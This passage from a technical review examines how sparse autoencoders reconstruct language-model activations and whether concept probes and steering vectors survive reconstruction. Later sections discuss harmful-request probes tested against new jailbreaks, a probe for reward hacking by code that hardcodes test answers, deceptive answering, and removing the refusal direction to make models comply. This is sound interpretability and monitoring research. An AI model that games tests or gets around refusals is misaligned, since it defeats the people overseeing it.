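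Preprocessing explains part of the difference. OpenAI's SAEs work on activations scaled to the same length. For one of them, the ratio was 1.03 on the scaled activations and 10.9 after converting the activations and reconstructions back to the original scale.

### Several latents for one direction

Reconstructing PC1 accurately is easy for an SAE. The trouble is that it can do so in many different ways. Take an activation with a component of 12 along PC1 and 0 along some perpendicular direction, written $(12, 0)$. One latent with decoder direction $(1, 0)$ and strength 12 reproduces it. So do two latents with directions $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$ and strength 10 each, because their perpendicular parts cancel:

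$$10\,(0.6,\ 0.8) + 10\,(0.6,\ -0.8) = (12,\ 0)$$

Delisle and Tan prove that infinitely many TopK SAEs reconstruct such an isolated component perfectly. TopK training limits how many latents are active but doesn't penalize how strongly they activate, so it doesn't favor the single latent. An $L_1$ penalty does, because it is 12 for the single latent and 20 for the pair.

The trained SAEs mostly used the second kind of solution. Delisle and Tan call latents that are partly aligned with PC1 "tiles", and each SAE had between 38 and 106 of them, about 1% of its latents that ever fire. Almost none of the tiles matched a latent in an SAE trained from another seed, with a match defined as a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between decoder directions. Latents that lie almost exactly along PC1 recurred in every run for five of the ten models, and the SAEs of the other five had none.

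Latents that fire on a large share of tokens show a different kind of redundancy. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found that they tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, in both JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, and Delisle and Tan note that some of these pairs in Gemma Scope align with PC1. The pairs form because a latent's strength can't be negative. A component that is often on either side of its mean therefore needs one latent for each side. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives this for an SAE that encodes a single number, where the optimal SAE uses one latent if the number is usually zero and two opposite latents if it isn't. The pairs disappear in SAEs whose latents can take negative strengths.

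Tiles distort the ranking of latents by importance. A standard way to measure a latent's importance is to set it to zero in the reconstruction and see how much the model's cross-entropy rises. In the example, removing one of the two latents leaves $(6, -8)$. The PC1 component is half as large as it should be, and the reconstruction has a component of −8 along a direction where the activation had none. This kind of spurious component causes most of the rise in cross-entropy. In GPT-2, removing only the part of each top latent perpendicular to PC1 reproduced 97.5% of the increase.

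A latent can therefore rank near the top because it cancels another latent's side effect. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and three of the Pythia models, 43 to 48 of the 50 most important latents had no counterpart in an SAE trained from another seed, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. When Delisle and Tan excluded latents with even slight PC1 alignment from the ranking, 77.5–96% of the top 50 had counterparts. In GPT-2, this exclusion also lowered the average importance of the top 50 from 0.097 to 0.013 nats of cross-entropy.

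### Training without PC1

Since PC1 is a single known direction, an SAE doesn't have to learn it. Delisle and Tan's "bypass" subtracts each activation's PC1 component, trains the SAE on what remains, and adds the exact component back to the reconstruction before the language model continues. This requires one extra number per token.

FVU outside PC1 fell in every model. In Qwen-2.5-7B it fell from 33.0% to 21.8%, a relative reduction of about a third. The relative reduction in the other models was between 0.8% and 4.9%. In GPT-2, for example, FVU outside PC1 fell from 14.1% to 13.7%. The increase in cross-entropy from splicing in the reconstruction also shrank, by 44% in Qwen and by 0.6–10.6% in the other models.

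The extra number used for the PC1 component doesn't account for the Qwen result. When Delisle and Tan reduced the budget to 63 latents plus the PC1 component, Qwen kept 99.4% of its improvement, while GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B kept between 68% and 80%.

Most of the improvement probably comes from latents that are no longer needed to reconstruct PC1. On massive activations, the standard SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen used about 63 of their 64 active latents on directions aligned with PC1. On ordinary tokens, the number was about three in GPT-2 and one in Pythia-1.4B, but 27 in Qwen. Bypass reduced Qwen's squared error outside PC1 by 88% on massive activations and 15% on ordinary tokens, but reduced GPT-2's by only 2% on ordinary tokens.

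Bypass therefore leaves most of the error in place. With PC1 bypassed, the SAEs still fail to reconstruct between 11% and 28% of the remaining variance. Bypass also changed the average accuracy of classifiers that used 20 latents to detect sentiment, news topic or emotion by less than one percentage point in every model.

### Does variance indicate importance?

The obvious defence of total FVU is that high-variance directions deserve their weight. Delisle and Tan tested this for the top two components by replacing one of them with its average value and measuring cross-entropy:

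| Model | Unedited | PC1 replaced | PC2 replaced | Random direction replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.93 | 4.73 | 4.22 | 3.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.75 | 2.60 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.58 | 8.44 | 2.58 | 2.59 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.76 | 3.09 | 2.67 | 2.76 |

PC1 clearly matters to the model, and Qwen collapses without it, but much of the information in PC1 is predictable from position. When Delisle and Tan replaced PC1 with its average at the same position in the passage, cross-entropy in GPT-2 and Llama barely changed. PC1 also has almost no information about the concepts in their classification tasks. Classifiers trained on GPT-2's activations averaged 80.0% accuracy with or without PC1, while one trained on PC1 alone reached 38.2%.

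Replacing single components can't show what the hundreds of low-variance components do together. Older work on other kinds of data suggested that their combined effect is large. Balestriero and LeCun found that low-variance directions worked better than high-variance ones for recognising objects. They also found that networks with the same reconstruction error could differ in accuracy from 50% to almost 90% on a ten-class image task. The mismatch between reconstruction and recognition was small for images without backgrounds and large for realistic photographs. These results concern pixels, where a background can account for most of the variance without affecting the label.

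*On Dimensional Linguistic Properties of the Word Embedding Space* (2019) studied fixed word vectors instead of a language model's activations. Groups of principal components with very different variance performed similarly on a number of tasks. The amount of syntactic information in a single component was also unrelated to its rank.

For a language model's own activations, Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, ran the most direct test. He computed the principal components of GPT-2's residual stream from 8,192 tokens of Wikipedia text and projected activations at blocks 3 to 8 onto the top ones. He then measured perplexity, the exponential of cross-entropy, on held-out text:

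| Components kept | Variance kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| All 768 | 100% | 47 |

The last 512 components hold about 0.1% of the variance, and removing them triples perplexity. Salfati also estimated the 128 middle-layer directions that best predict the final layer's output in Mistral 7B, which has 4,096-dimensional activations. These directions overlapped by only 4% with the top 128 principal components, compared with about 3% for two random 128-dimensional subspaces on the usual measure. However, the estimate used only 8,192 tokens, which is very few for 4,096 dimensions, so part of the mismatch could be noise.

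Salfati's explanation is that a direction's importance is the product of two things:

$$\text{importance}(d) = \text{variance}(d) \times \text{sensitivity}(d)$$

Sensitivity is how much the model's output changes when the activation changes along a given direction. It was estimated by adding random noise along one principal component at a time, scaled to 1% of the activation's length, and measuring the change in the model's next-token predictions. Sensitivity was roughly equal for all 768 components.

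The formula is reasonable, but this measurement doesn't support his conclusion that importance is spread broadly and no direction is safe to discard. If sensitivity is uniform, importance is proportional to variance, so the top eight components would have about 95% of the importance and keeping only those should do little harm. Either low-variance components have a higher sensitivity than the noise test detected, or the formula breaks down when so many components are removed at once.

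Massive activations may explain much of the puzzle. In Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 experiment, the same SAEs' total FVU was about 22 times higher on ordinary tokens than on all tokens, although their error per token was similar. An ordinary token's variance is therefore only about 1/22 of the average. By that estimate, the 0.1% of total variance that Salfati discards along the last 512 components would be about 2% of an ordinary token's variance, and the 5% that he discards when he keeps eight components would be about all of it. These figures are rough because the two experiments use different text samples, but they suggest that in GPT-2 "95% of the variance" mostly describes a few unusual tokens, while perplexity is an average over all tokens.

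A comparison of several models fits this explanation. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) measures how widely variance spreads at the final layer with the participation ratio:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance along component $i$. The ratio is 1 if one component has all the variance, and equals the number of dimensions if every component has the same amount. It was 1.4 for the small GPT-2 model, and keeping only the top 32 components raised perplexity from 29 to 269. In Pythia and Qwen models, the ratio was between 23 and 113. These models still needed many directions, but the highest-variance directions were roughly the same as the ones that mattered most for the output.

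That result covers only the final layer. In the middle layers, where Delisle and Tan trained most of their SAEs, PC1 dominates Pythia and Qwen as well.

### The missing spectrum

No published study appears to plot an SAE's error along every principal component. Delisle and Tan's measurement is the most detailed, but it only separates PC1 from all the other components combined.

Under reverse water-filling, the curve would reach 100% at the waterline and stay there for all components with less variance. For GPT-2, the SAE's total error is 0.44% of the variance. The last 512 components hold only about 0.1% of the variance, so the top 256 must contribute at least 0.34% to the error. No component's error can exceed the waterline, so the waterline is at least 0.0013% of the total variance. At most about 75 of the last 512 components can have more variance than this. An ideal code with the SAE's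 total error would therefore return the mean along more than 430 of GPT-2's 768 components.

The GPT-2 SAE probably doesn't lose the last 512 principal components entirely. In Delisle and Tan's test, splicing its reconstruction into the model raised cross-entropy by 0.08 nats. Salfati's removal of those components raised it by about 1.1 nats, even though it discarded only a quarter as much variance. The comparison isn't exact, because Salfati intervened on blocks 3 to 8 and the splice replaces activations at one layer, but a 14-fold difference is hard to explain if the SAE loses the same components. The SAE more likely preserves part of the variance along many of them, because one latent's decoder direction can overlap with hundreds of principal components.

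Directional FVU for each principal component would settle the matter. Computing it requires only the activations and reconstructions that any SAE evaluation already produces.

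## Concept probes on reconstructed activations

A concept probe can show whether an SAE preserves a particular direction, without the need to compute the error along every principal component. There are four ways to run this test, and the same SAE can pass one and fail another, although papers tend to call them all "SAE probing".

### Four probes

An activation is the sum of its reconstruction and its error vector, so every probe margin splits exactly into two parts:

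$$w \cdot x + b = (w \cdot \hat{x} + b) + w \cdot e$$

A fixed probe is trained on the original activations and applied to their reconstructions with the same weights and threshold. Its margin is off by $w \cdot e$, the error along the probe direction times the length of $w$, so this test is the closest to directional FVU. It is the relevant test for anyone who already has a working probe.

A retrained probe learns new weights from reconstructed activations. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) does this with logistic regression on four text-classification datasets. The new weights can compensate for shrinkage or a constant offset, and the probe can use another direction if the original one is gone. *FaithfulSAE* also averages the vectors over all the tokens of a text before classifying it, which makes the test easier because errors that differ from token to token partly cancel.

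An error probe learns to detect the concept from the error vector alone. The table shows how these three probes behave on the concept from the earlier example, which a probe on the original activations detects with 97.7% accuracy:

| What the SAE does to the concept's component | Fixed probe | Retrained probe | Error probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructs it exactly | 97.7% | 97.7% | 50% |
| Shrinks it to half | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
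| Adds a constant 1.5 | 57.9% | 97.7% | 50% |
| Returns the mean, but preserves a copy along another direction | 50% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Returns the mean, and there is no copy | 50% | 50% | 97.7% |

A successful probe on the error vector doesn't prove that the concept is missing from the reconstruction, because shrinkage leaves a scaled-down copy of the concept's component in both vectors. Such copies are probably common, since Engels and colleagues predicted much of the error vector with a linear function of the activation.

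The fourth kind, a latent probe, takes the latents' activation strengths as input. A probe on the reconstruction is already a restricted latent probe, because the reconstruction is a weighted sum of decoder directions $d_i$:

$$w \cdot \hat{x} = \sum_i z_i \,(w \cdot d_i) + w \cdot b_{\text{dec}}$$

A probe on all the latents can choose its weights freely instead of using $w \cdot d_i$, so it can fit anything a retrained probe can fit, and more. Suppose one latent fires on true statements and another on false ones, but their decoder directions nearly coincide. The latent probe can separate the statements, even though their reconstructions are almost the same. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) uses a probe on all 16,384 latents of an SAE for Pythia-160M, but only as a sanity check that lower reconstruction error hasn't degraded the features.

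Most studies train probes on a few latents instead of the full reconstruction. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) follows the usual method of ranking latents by how much their average activation differs between the two classes, keeping the top $k$, and training a linear probe on those. This tests whether the concept is concentrated in a few latents. A concept spread thinly over 500 latents would fail the test even if the reconstruction preserved it perfectly.

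### Why probe weights favor low-variance directions

The corrected probe of Marks and Tegmark is the best linear classifier if both classes are normally distributed with the same within-class covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Its weights are

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu^+ - \mu^-)$$

Along each principal axis of $\Sigma$, the weight is the difference between the class means divided by the within-class variance. A small difference along a low-variance direction can therefore get far more weight than a large difference along a high-variance one.

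Suppose a concept moves activations by 6 along one direction and by 2 along a perpendicular one, and the within-class variances along them are 100 and 0.25 respectively. The weights are then proportional to $6/100 = 0.06$ and $2/0.25 = 8$. The second direction has 133 times the weight of the first, although the concept moves activations only a third as far along it. The weight vector is 71 degrees from the difference of means. A classifier that uses the weight vector is 97.8% accurate, while one that uses the difference of means is only 63% accurate.

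Now suppose an SAE reproduces the noisy component exactly and replaces the quiet one with its mean. If the classes are equally common, the SAE explains 98.9% of the variance. Directional FVU along the difference of means is 0.1%, so by that measure the SAE has preserved the concept. Along the probe direction, however, FVU is 96%, and the probe's accuracy falls from 97.8% to 62%. Retraining the probe doesn't help, because nothing else in the reconstruction separates the classes.

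A probe can depend on a direction that the concept doesn't affect. Suppose one component of the activation is the concept, +1 or −1, plus noise with a standard deviation of 2, and a second component is the same noise. The concept moves activations only along the first component, but the best probe subtracts the second from the first, which cancels the noise and gives perfect accuracy. An SAE that drops the second component preserves the concept's entire effect on the activations, yet the probe's accuracy falls to 69%, and directional FVU along the probe direction is 400%.

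"The direction of a concept" can mean either the difference of means or the probe weights. The difference of means is how the average activation shifts when the concept is present, and people use vectors of this kind, such as the refusal direction, for steering. Probe weights are used to detect the concept against everything else that varies. Squared-error training is more likely to preserve the difference of means, because it often has large components along high-variance directions.

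Most real probes lie somewhere between the two. Researchers usually regularise probes by penalising large weights, which is roughly like adding a constant to every variance before dividing. In the example, adding 1 reduces the ratio of the weights from 133 to 27 and lowers accuracy by less than two points. With a very large constant, the probe direction becomes the difference of means.

The choice of penalty changes real probes a lot. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) trained one unregularised and three regularised logistic-regression truth probes for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. All four had training accuracy between 98% and 100%. But the regularised probes shared only about 23, 18 and 4 of the unregularised probe's 30 SAE latents with the largest weights, in order of increasing penalty. The same SAE could therefore have a different directional FVU for each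 probe.

### Probes on a few latents

Early latent probes were a test of the SAE's dictionary. Gao and colleagues wanted to know whether SAEs recover features that people expect a language model to have, such as sentiment or the language of a text. They collected 61 binary classification tasks and trained a separate logistic-regression probe on every latent for each task. The "probe loss" of the task is the cross-entropy of the best one:

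$$\min_{i,\,w,\,b} \; -\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \log \sigma(w z_i + b) + (1-y)\log(1 - \sigma(w z_i + b))\,\big]$$

Here $y$ is the label, 0 or 1, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a number into a probability. On GPT-2, scores generally improved with more latents, but as the number of active latents grew, they improved and then got worse. TopK SAEs mostly beat the older kind, and both did much better than the individual entries of the residual stream. On GPT-4 activations, the score improved during training even though training used no labels. Gao and colleagues point out that the metric's main weakness is assuming we know which features are natural.

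A low probe loss shows that one of the encoder's directions detects a concept, but it doesn't measure reconstruction. Gao and colleagues compute the loss from each latent's value before TopK sets most of them to zero, so $z_i$ is a linear function of the activation. A latent can therefore have an excellent probe loss and still rarely be among the $k$ largest, in which case it contributes almost nothing to the reconstruction.

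The broadest test of latent probes is by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, with 113 binary classification datasets. The tasks include the occupation of a named person, whether a headline ran on the front page, and whether one sentence implies another. The study used two kinds of input:

- The baseline probes took the residual-stream activation at the last token of the prompt, from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B.
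- The SAE probes took the strengths of 16 or 128 latents that a Gemma Scope SAE computed from the same activation, selected by the difference in mean strength between classes.

Neither input is a reconstruction. The results therefore bear on directional error only indirectly.

Kantamneni and colleagues scored probes by AUC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. They compared two toolkits, one with five ordinary methods and the other with those five plus SAE probes. For each dataset, they picked the method from each toolkit that did best on validation data and recorded its AUC on test data. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test AUC was slightly lower with SAE probes included.

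Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes on a few interpretable SAE latents gave no meaningful average improvement when training data were poor. This held at every setting they tried, including as few as two training examples, classes as imbalanced as 5% to 95%, and up to half of the labels flipped. SAE probes also generalised worse than logistic regression on most of eight datasets with altered test prompts. One latent detected the English phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC was 0.64 after translation into French because it didn't fire on the French phrase.

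SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets when both used only the last token. Taking each latent's maximum over the whole prompt raised this to 19.6%. The figure fell to 8.7% when Kantamneni and colleagues also gave the baselines the whole prompt, through a probe that learns which tokens to weight.

One of the study's preliminary results does bear on reconstruction. Probes worked better on SAEs with more active latents, while the total number of latents hardly mattered. The earlier sparsity argument predicts this pattern if the concepts are faint rather than rare, but the pattern could also arise because a denser SAE gives the probe more nonzero inputs to choose from.

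Kantamneni and Engels expected SAE probes to lose when data were plentiful, because SAEs are lossy. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they argue that reconstruction loss may also be a poor proxy for performance on the tasks people care about. Newer SAE designs have lower reconstruction error at the same sparsity, but across eight designs for Gemma-2-2B, the improvement in probing was small and not statistically significant. A commenter on the post objected that testing a single layer favors dense probes. If the model represents the concept with a few features at another layer, a dense probe can still combine many weakly correlated features at the tested layer, which a probe on 16 latents can't do.

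*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, 2025) compared dense residual-stream probes with SAE feature probes on detecting whether a question is answerable. The dense probes did better within each domain, but both kinds gave erratic results in new domains.

### Harmful requests in new jailbreaks

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained dense probes, latent probes and retrained probes on the same task, which makes their study much more informative about reconstruction. The task was to detect prompts that ask for something harmful, including those where a jailbreak (text meant to get around a model's safety training) stops the model from refusing.

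The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a collection for testing safety, with harmless instructions from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The team also built harmless prompts that look harmful by wrapping a request in an innocent instruction, such as counting its words. The out-of-distribution set came from other sources:

- AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests
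- a benchmark of prompts that models often refuse by mistake
- an internal set of chat data

The out-of-distribution set also had new jailbreaks and innocent instructions. The training prompts used four jailbreaks, including a role-play scenario and a machine-generated string of characters, and the out-of-distribution prompts used two others. There were 4,046 training, 1,014 validation and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples.

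All the probes used layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. An ordinary linear probe on its activations was nearly perfect everywhere. The table gives that probe's AUC and how much lower the AUC was for a probe trained on reconstructions:

| | Training data | Held-out data, same distribution | Out-of-distribution data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on activations | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Loss with the Gemma Scope SAE | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
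| Loss with an SAE fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On familiar data, the reconstruction kept almost all the information the probe used. On new jailbreaks, the Gemma Scope probe's AUC was about 0.95, so it ranked a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about 5% of pairs, compared with 0.1% or less for the probe on activations.

A probe on the best single latent couldn't fit the training data. Probes on roughly five to 20 latents came close to the dense probe on familiar data but again did worse on the new jailbreaks. Smith and colleagues had expected them to do better there, because a probe with few inputs has less room to pick up accidental features of its training set.

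The team suspected that the original SAEs were at fault because they had not been trained on the model's own replies, so it trained new SAEs on chat data and fine-tuned the existing ones. Each approach closed about half the gap between latent probes and the dense probe. Fine-tuning recovered only about a fifth of the out-of-distribution loss for probes on reconstructions, reducing it from 0.048 to 0.039. The two gaps come from different probes, and SAE training is noisy, but the comparison suggests that fine-tuning did more to concentrate the concept in fewer latents than to restore missing information. Adding the probe's own prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference.

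Smith and colleagues conclude that SAEs discard information relevant to the concept. This is plausible, but a retrained probe can't quite establish it. If the SAE poorly reconstructs the faint directions that distinguish harmful requests in general, the retrained probe will rely more on other differences between HarmBench and Alpaca, some of which won't carry over to new jailbreaks. The drop in performance would then come from both missing information and worse probe weights. Applying the original probe to the reconstructions would help separate these causes, as would training a probe on reconstructions of the new prompts.

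In the online discussion of the study, Marks, a co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, objected to using probes on a few latents as a test of SAEs. He argued that even if an SAE decomposed activations perfectly into understandable latents, probes on those latents might not generalise better than dense ones. In his view, the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which is not really a claim about SAEs. A member of the team replied that harmful intent is a task people care about, and that the size of the gap implies that the SAE failed to find the right concepts. However, the study lists as one possible explanation that harmful intent isn't a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would fail.

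Marks's objection is sound for the latent probes, but it doesn't apply to the probes on reconstructions, which did worse even though they could use every dimension of the vector.

### What labels and datasets put into a probe

A probe learns whatever separates its two sets of examples, which may not be the concept it is named after. Kantamneni and colleagues found several cases of this by looking at which latents separated the classes well. On a dataset of human and ChatGPT text, one latent reached an AUC of 0.82 and fired mostly on punctuation. The AI-written texts tended to end with a period and the human ones with a space. On three news-topic tasks, a single latent that appeared to track text length had an AUC of about 0.99.

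Smith and colleagues had the same problem. One of the best latents for separating HarmBench from Alpaca responded to question marks, because only Alpaca contained questions. They normalised the formatting of both datasets before running the experiments above. They note that this slightly disadvantages SAEs in the comparison, because SAEs helped find the flaws and the dense probe then benefited from the cleaner data.

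*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* reports the related problem that SAE latents can favor simple correlates of reasoning. Cues like punctuation probably make SAEs look better than they are in reconstruction tests. The type of the last token tends to be easy to reconstruct, so a probe that relies on it can still work on the reconstruction even if the SAE has lost the concept the researcher intended to probe.

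Wrong labels are harder to interpret. CoLA is a standard dataset of sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 of its sentences, and the majority disagreed with 25% of the labels. They then compared three classifiers:

- logistic regression on activations
- a probe on 128 latents
- a single latent that fires on ungrammatical text

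All three were about equally accurate on the corrected labels overall. On the sentences with wrong labels, the single latent did best and logistic regression did worst, presumably because logistic regression had learned some of the errors. If an SAE lowers a probe's accuracy on labels like these, part of the drop may come from the probe no longer reproducing the annotators' mistakes. The single latent's success is evidence about the encoder, but it doesn't tell us whether the reconstruction preserves grammaticality.

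Benchmark scores are also noisy. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audits SAEBench, the standard suite for evaluating SAEs. Two SAEBench metrics, including one that measures how removing latents affects concept probes, failed several of the audit's checks. The other metrics varied more across repeated runs on the same SAE than researchers had assumed.

### A probe margin that lies mostly in the error

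Tiwari and colleagues come closest to measuring the split $w \cdot x = w \cdot \hat{x} + w \cdot e$ for a real probe. In an appendix, they report how much of a probe's margin survives reconstruction:

| Input to the probe | Margin | Share of original |
|---|---|---|
| Original activation | 3.84 | 100% |
| Reconstruction | 1.00 | 26% |
| Error vector | 2.84 | 74% |

These numbers come from a published probe for reward hacking at layer 20 of Qwen3-8B, with a Qwen-Scope SAE for the same layer. The probe distinguishes correct code from code that passes the visible tests by hardcoding their answers. The paper's main subject is a different probe, a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct.

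Tiwari and colleagues also removed latents and measured how often the probe changed its classification. Removing the 50 latents that contributed most to the margin flipped 32.7% of predictions on the reconstruction, but only 2.1% on the original activation, where the error vector still supplied most of the margin. An explanation of this probe based on the SAE would therefore cover about a quarter of it. Tiwari and colleagues warn that researchers should check that an SAE preserves a probe's signal before interpreting experiments on its latents.

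The 26% doesn't measure how much accuracy the probe would lose. Uniform shrinkage would change no predictions, as in the earlier example, but erasing the margin on three quarters of the examples would make the probe useless on them. A constant offset along the probe direction could also reduce the average margin without bringing the two classes closer together. Reporting the average and spread of the margin for each class would distinguish these cases.

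For the truth probe, Tiwari and colleagues instead compared the SAE's reconstructions with the activations, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.89 and a normalised squared error of 0.21. These two measurements are nearly redundant, because a reconstruction with a cosine similarity of $c$ and the best possible length leaves $1 - c^2$ of the squared length unexplained, which is 0.21 for $c = 0.89$. Like total FVU, both are computed over the whole vector, so they don't show how well the SAE reconstructs the truth direction.

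The truth probe and the code probe were also fitted differently. The truth probe comes from a regression that predicts activations from whether a statement is true and whether it contains a negation, so, like the difference of means, it describes how activations change with truth. The code probe is an ordinary trained linear probe, so it probably leans toward low-variance directions. That could be why so much of its margin ended up in the error, but the two results also differ in model, SAE and task, and nobody has run both kinds of probe on the same SAE and concept.

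### Information that the model may not use

A probe can detect information that has no effect on what the model does. If an SAE drops such information, it may be worse for probing but no worse as a description of the model's computation. One participant in the discussion with Marks suggested that an SAE might learn the model's own concept of harmful intent, which could differ slightly from the one in a benchmark. The participant thought that predicting the model's behavior, such as whether it will refuse, would be a fairer test.

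Tiwari and colleagues tested this for the truth probe. They told the model to answer factual questions deceptively and took activations just before it answered "True" or "False". They ranked the SAE's 16,384 latents by how closely each decoder direction aligns with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer is to the latent's strength. The two rankings shared only two of their top 16 latents and only 22 of their top 200.

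Next they removed groups of 16 latents from the activation and counted how often the answer changed. The probe shift is the relative change in the probe's margin:

| Latents removed | Answers changed | Probe shift |
|---|---|---|
| Learned selection, by actual contribution to the probe margin | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Most sensitive | 5.4% | 0.06 |
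| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The latents most aligned with the probe affected the probe three times as much as those high in both rankings, but affected the answer only half as much. So some of what the probe detects seems to have little influence on the model. The difference in effect on answers was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the latents on one half of the data and tested them on the other. Removing the latents high in both rankings then changed 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for a group of the same size that ranked high only for the probe.

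But when Tiwari and colleagues removed the whole truth direction from the activation, 18.1% of the model's answers changed, so an SAE that lost this direction would change the model's behavior as well as the probe's accuracy. The effect has little to do with honesty, because the direction seems to push the model toward answering "True" whether or not the statement is true. In one test on 800 statements, removing the latents high in both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and four from "False" to "True", and the model's accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

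These experiments removed latents from the original activation, so the error vector stayed in place. They show that some latents affect the answer through the truth direction, but not how much of that effect would remain if the reconstruction replaced the activation.

Losing a direction in reconstruction matters to someone who uses a probe as a monitor, even if the model doesn't use that direction. For example, the harmful-intent probe in the DeepMind study would be useful for flagging dangerous prompts whether or not the model's refusals depend on the same direction.

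Conversely, an SAE can lose something that the model uses but no concept probe detects. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) splits the activations of Gemma-2-2B into a "live" part with 768 to 1,792 dimensions and a "quiet" remainder. Dropping the quiet part left accuracy on a suite of probing tasks about the same at layer 12 and raised it slightly at layer 20. But in splice tests, activations without the quiet part recovered only 92–95% of the model's cross-entropy. Adding the quiet part back to an SAE's reconstruction of the live part raised the recovered share from 89–94% to 99%.

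## Rebuilding a known concept vector

A probe may depend on a direction that has no effect on the model's behavior. Steering vectors largely avoid this problem, because researchers have already checked that adding the vector to activations changes what the model writes. The usual steering vector is the difference of class means:

$$r = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

The best-known example is the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues computed in 2024 from harmful and harmless instructions. Removing it from a chat model's activations makes the model comply with many requests it would otherwise refuse, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. If SAE latents describe what the model computes, a few of them should be enough to rebuild this vector.

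### Two tests of a rebuild

One test is the reconstructed difference of means. It passes every activation of both classes through the SAE and subtracts the average reconstructions. The decoder's constant vector cancels, which leaves

$$\hat r = \sum_i \Delta_i\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, and $\Delta_i$ is the latent's average strength on texts with the concept minus its average on texts without it. The cosine similarity between $r$ and $\hat r$ measures whether they point the same way. The relative squared error, $\lVert r - \hat r\rVert^2 / \lVert r\rVert^2$, also counts differences in length. An SAE that shrinks the vector to half its length has a cosine of 1 and a relative error of 25%. One that preserves $r$ but adds a perpendicular part three quarters as long has a cosine of 0.8 and a relative error of 56%.

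Averaging over prompts reduces the effect of noise. In the earlier probe example, pure noise lowered the probe's accuracy by about seven points. With 64 prompts in each class, the same noise would typically change the distance between the class means by only about 5%. An SAE can therefore rebuild a concept vector well and still lower the accuracy of a classifier that works on one prompt at a time.

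The other test, sparse approximation, doesn't use the encoder. It looks for $k$ decoder directions and coefficients $c_i$ that minimise

$$\Big\lVert r - \sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i\, d_i \Big\rVert^2$$

and plots the error or the cosine against $k$. With the best coefficients, the relative error is one minus the squared cosine.

A sparse approximation can fail even when the reconstructed difference of means is accurate, because $\hat r$ can combine any number of latents. An SAE with 75 active latents can use a different 75 on each of 128 prompts, so as many as 9,600 latents may contribute. Suppose $r$ is the sum of 100 perpendicular decoder directions with equal coefficients. The reconstructed difference could be perfect, but the best ten directions would only reach a cosine of 0.32 with $r$. A sparse approximation can also succeed when the reconstructed difference is inaccurate, if the decoder has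 the right direction but the encoder doesn't activate that latent on the prompts.

Sparse approximation also needs a control, because a large dictionary can partly approximate almost any vector. By a rough calculation, a combination of the best 100 of 32,768 random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space reaches a cosine of about 0.5 with any given vector.

### Encoding the vector itself

Feeding $r$ to the SAE as if it were an activation, and seeing which latents fire, is a misleading substitute for the two tests. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) explain why in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* They encoded a steering vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or changes) in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, using a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents. The two strongest latents had strengths of 95.0 and 36.3. When they encoded a vector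 of zeros, the same two latents were strongest, at 89.1 and 35.9. These latents were also strongest for the other six behaviors they tried.

The steering vectors were much shorter than ordinary activations, so the encoder's constant vector determined most of the result. Scaling the vectors up doesn't fix this, because ordinary activations have a large negative component along the strongest latent's direction, whatever the text, and the encoder's constant offsets it. Subtracting one class mean from the other removes that shared component, so the constant has nothing to offset.

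Negative coefficients are a deeper problem. If activations are sums of features with positive strengths, the difference between two activations needs coefficients of both signs. Mayne and colleagues ranked latents by how much their strength differed between the two classes. For every behavior, 44 to 58 of the top 100 were stronger on the class without the behavior. Encoding $r$ directly sets such latents to zero, and it can also activate unrelated ones. For example, one latent fired mainly on the non-corrigible prompts, so $r$ had a negative component along it. Another latent with a nearly opposite direction (cosine −0.82) then fired on $r$, although it rarely fired on either class of prompts.

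Mayne and colleagues propose encoding the activations of both classes and then subtracting, which gives exactly the $\Delta_i$ above. The SAE then only receives ordinary activations, and the coefficients can be negative, but the result includes the reconstruction errors from both classes.

### The refusal direction in a small chat model

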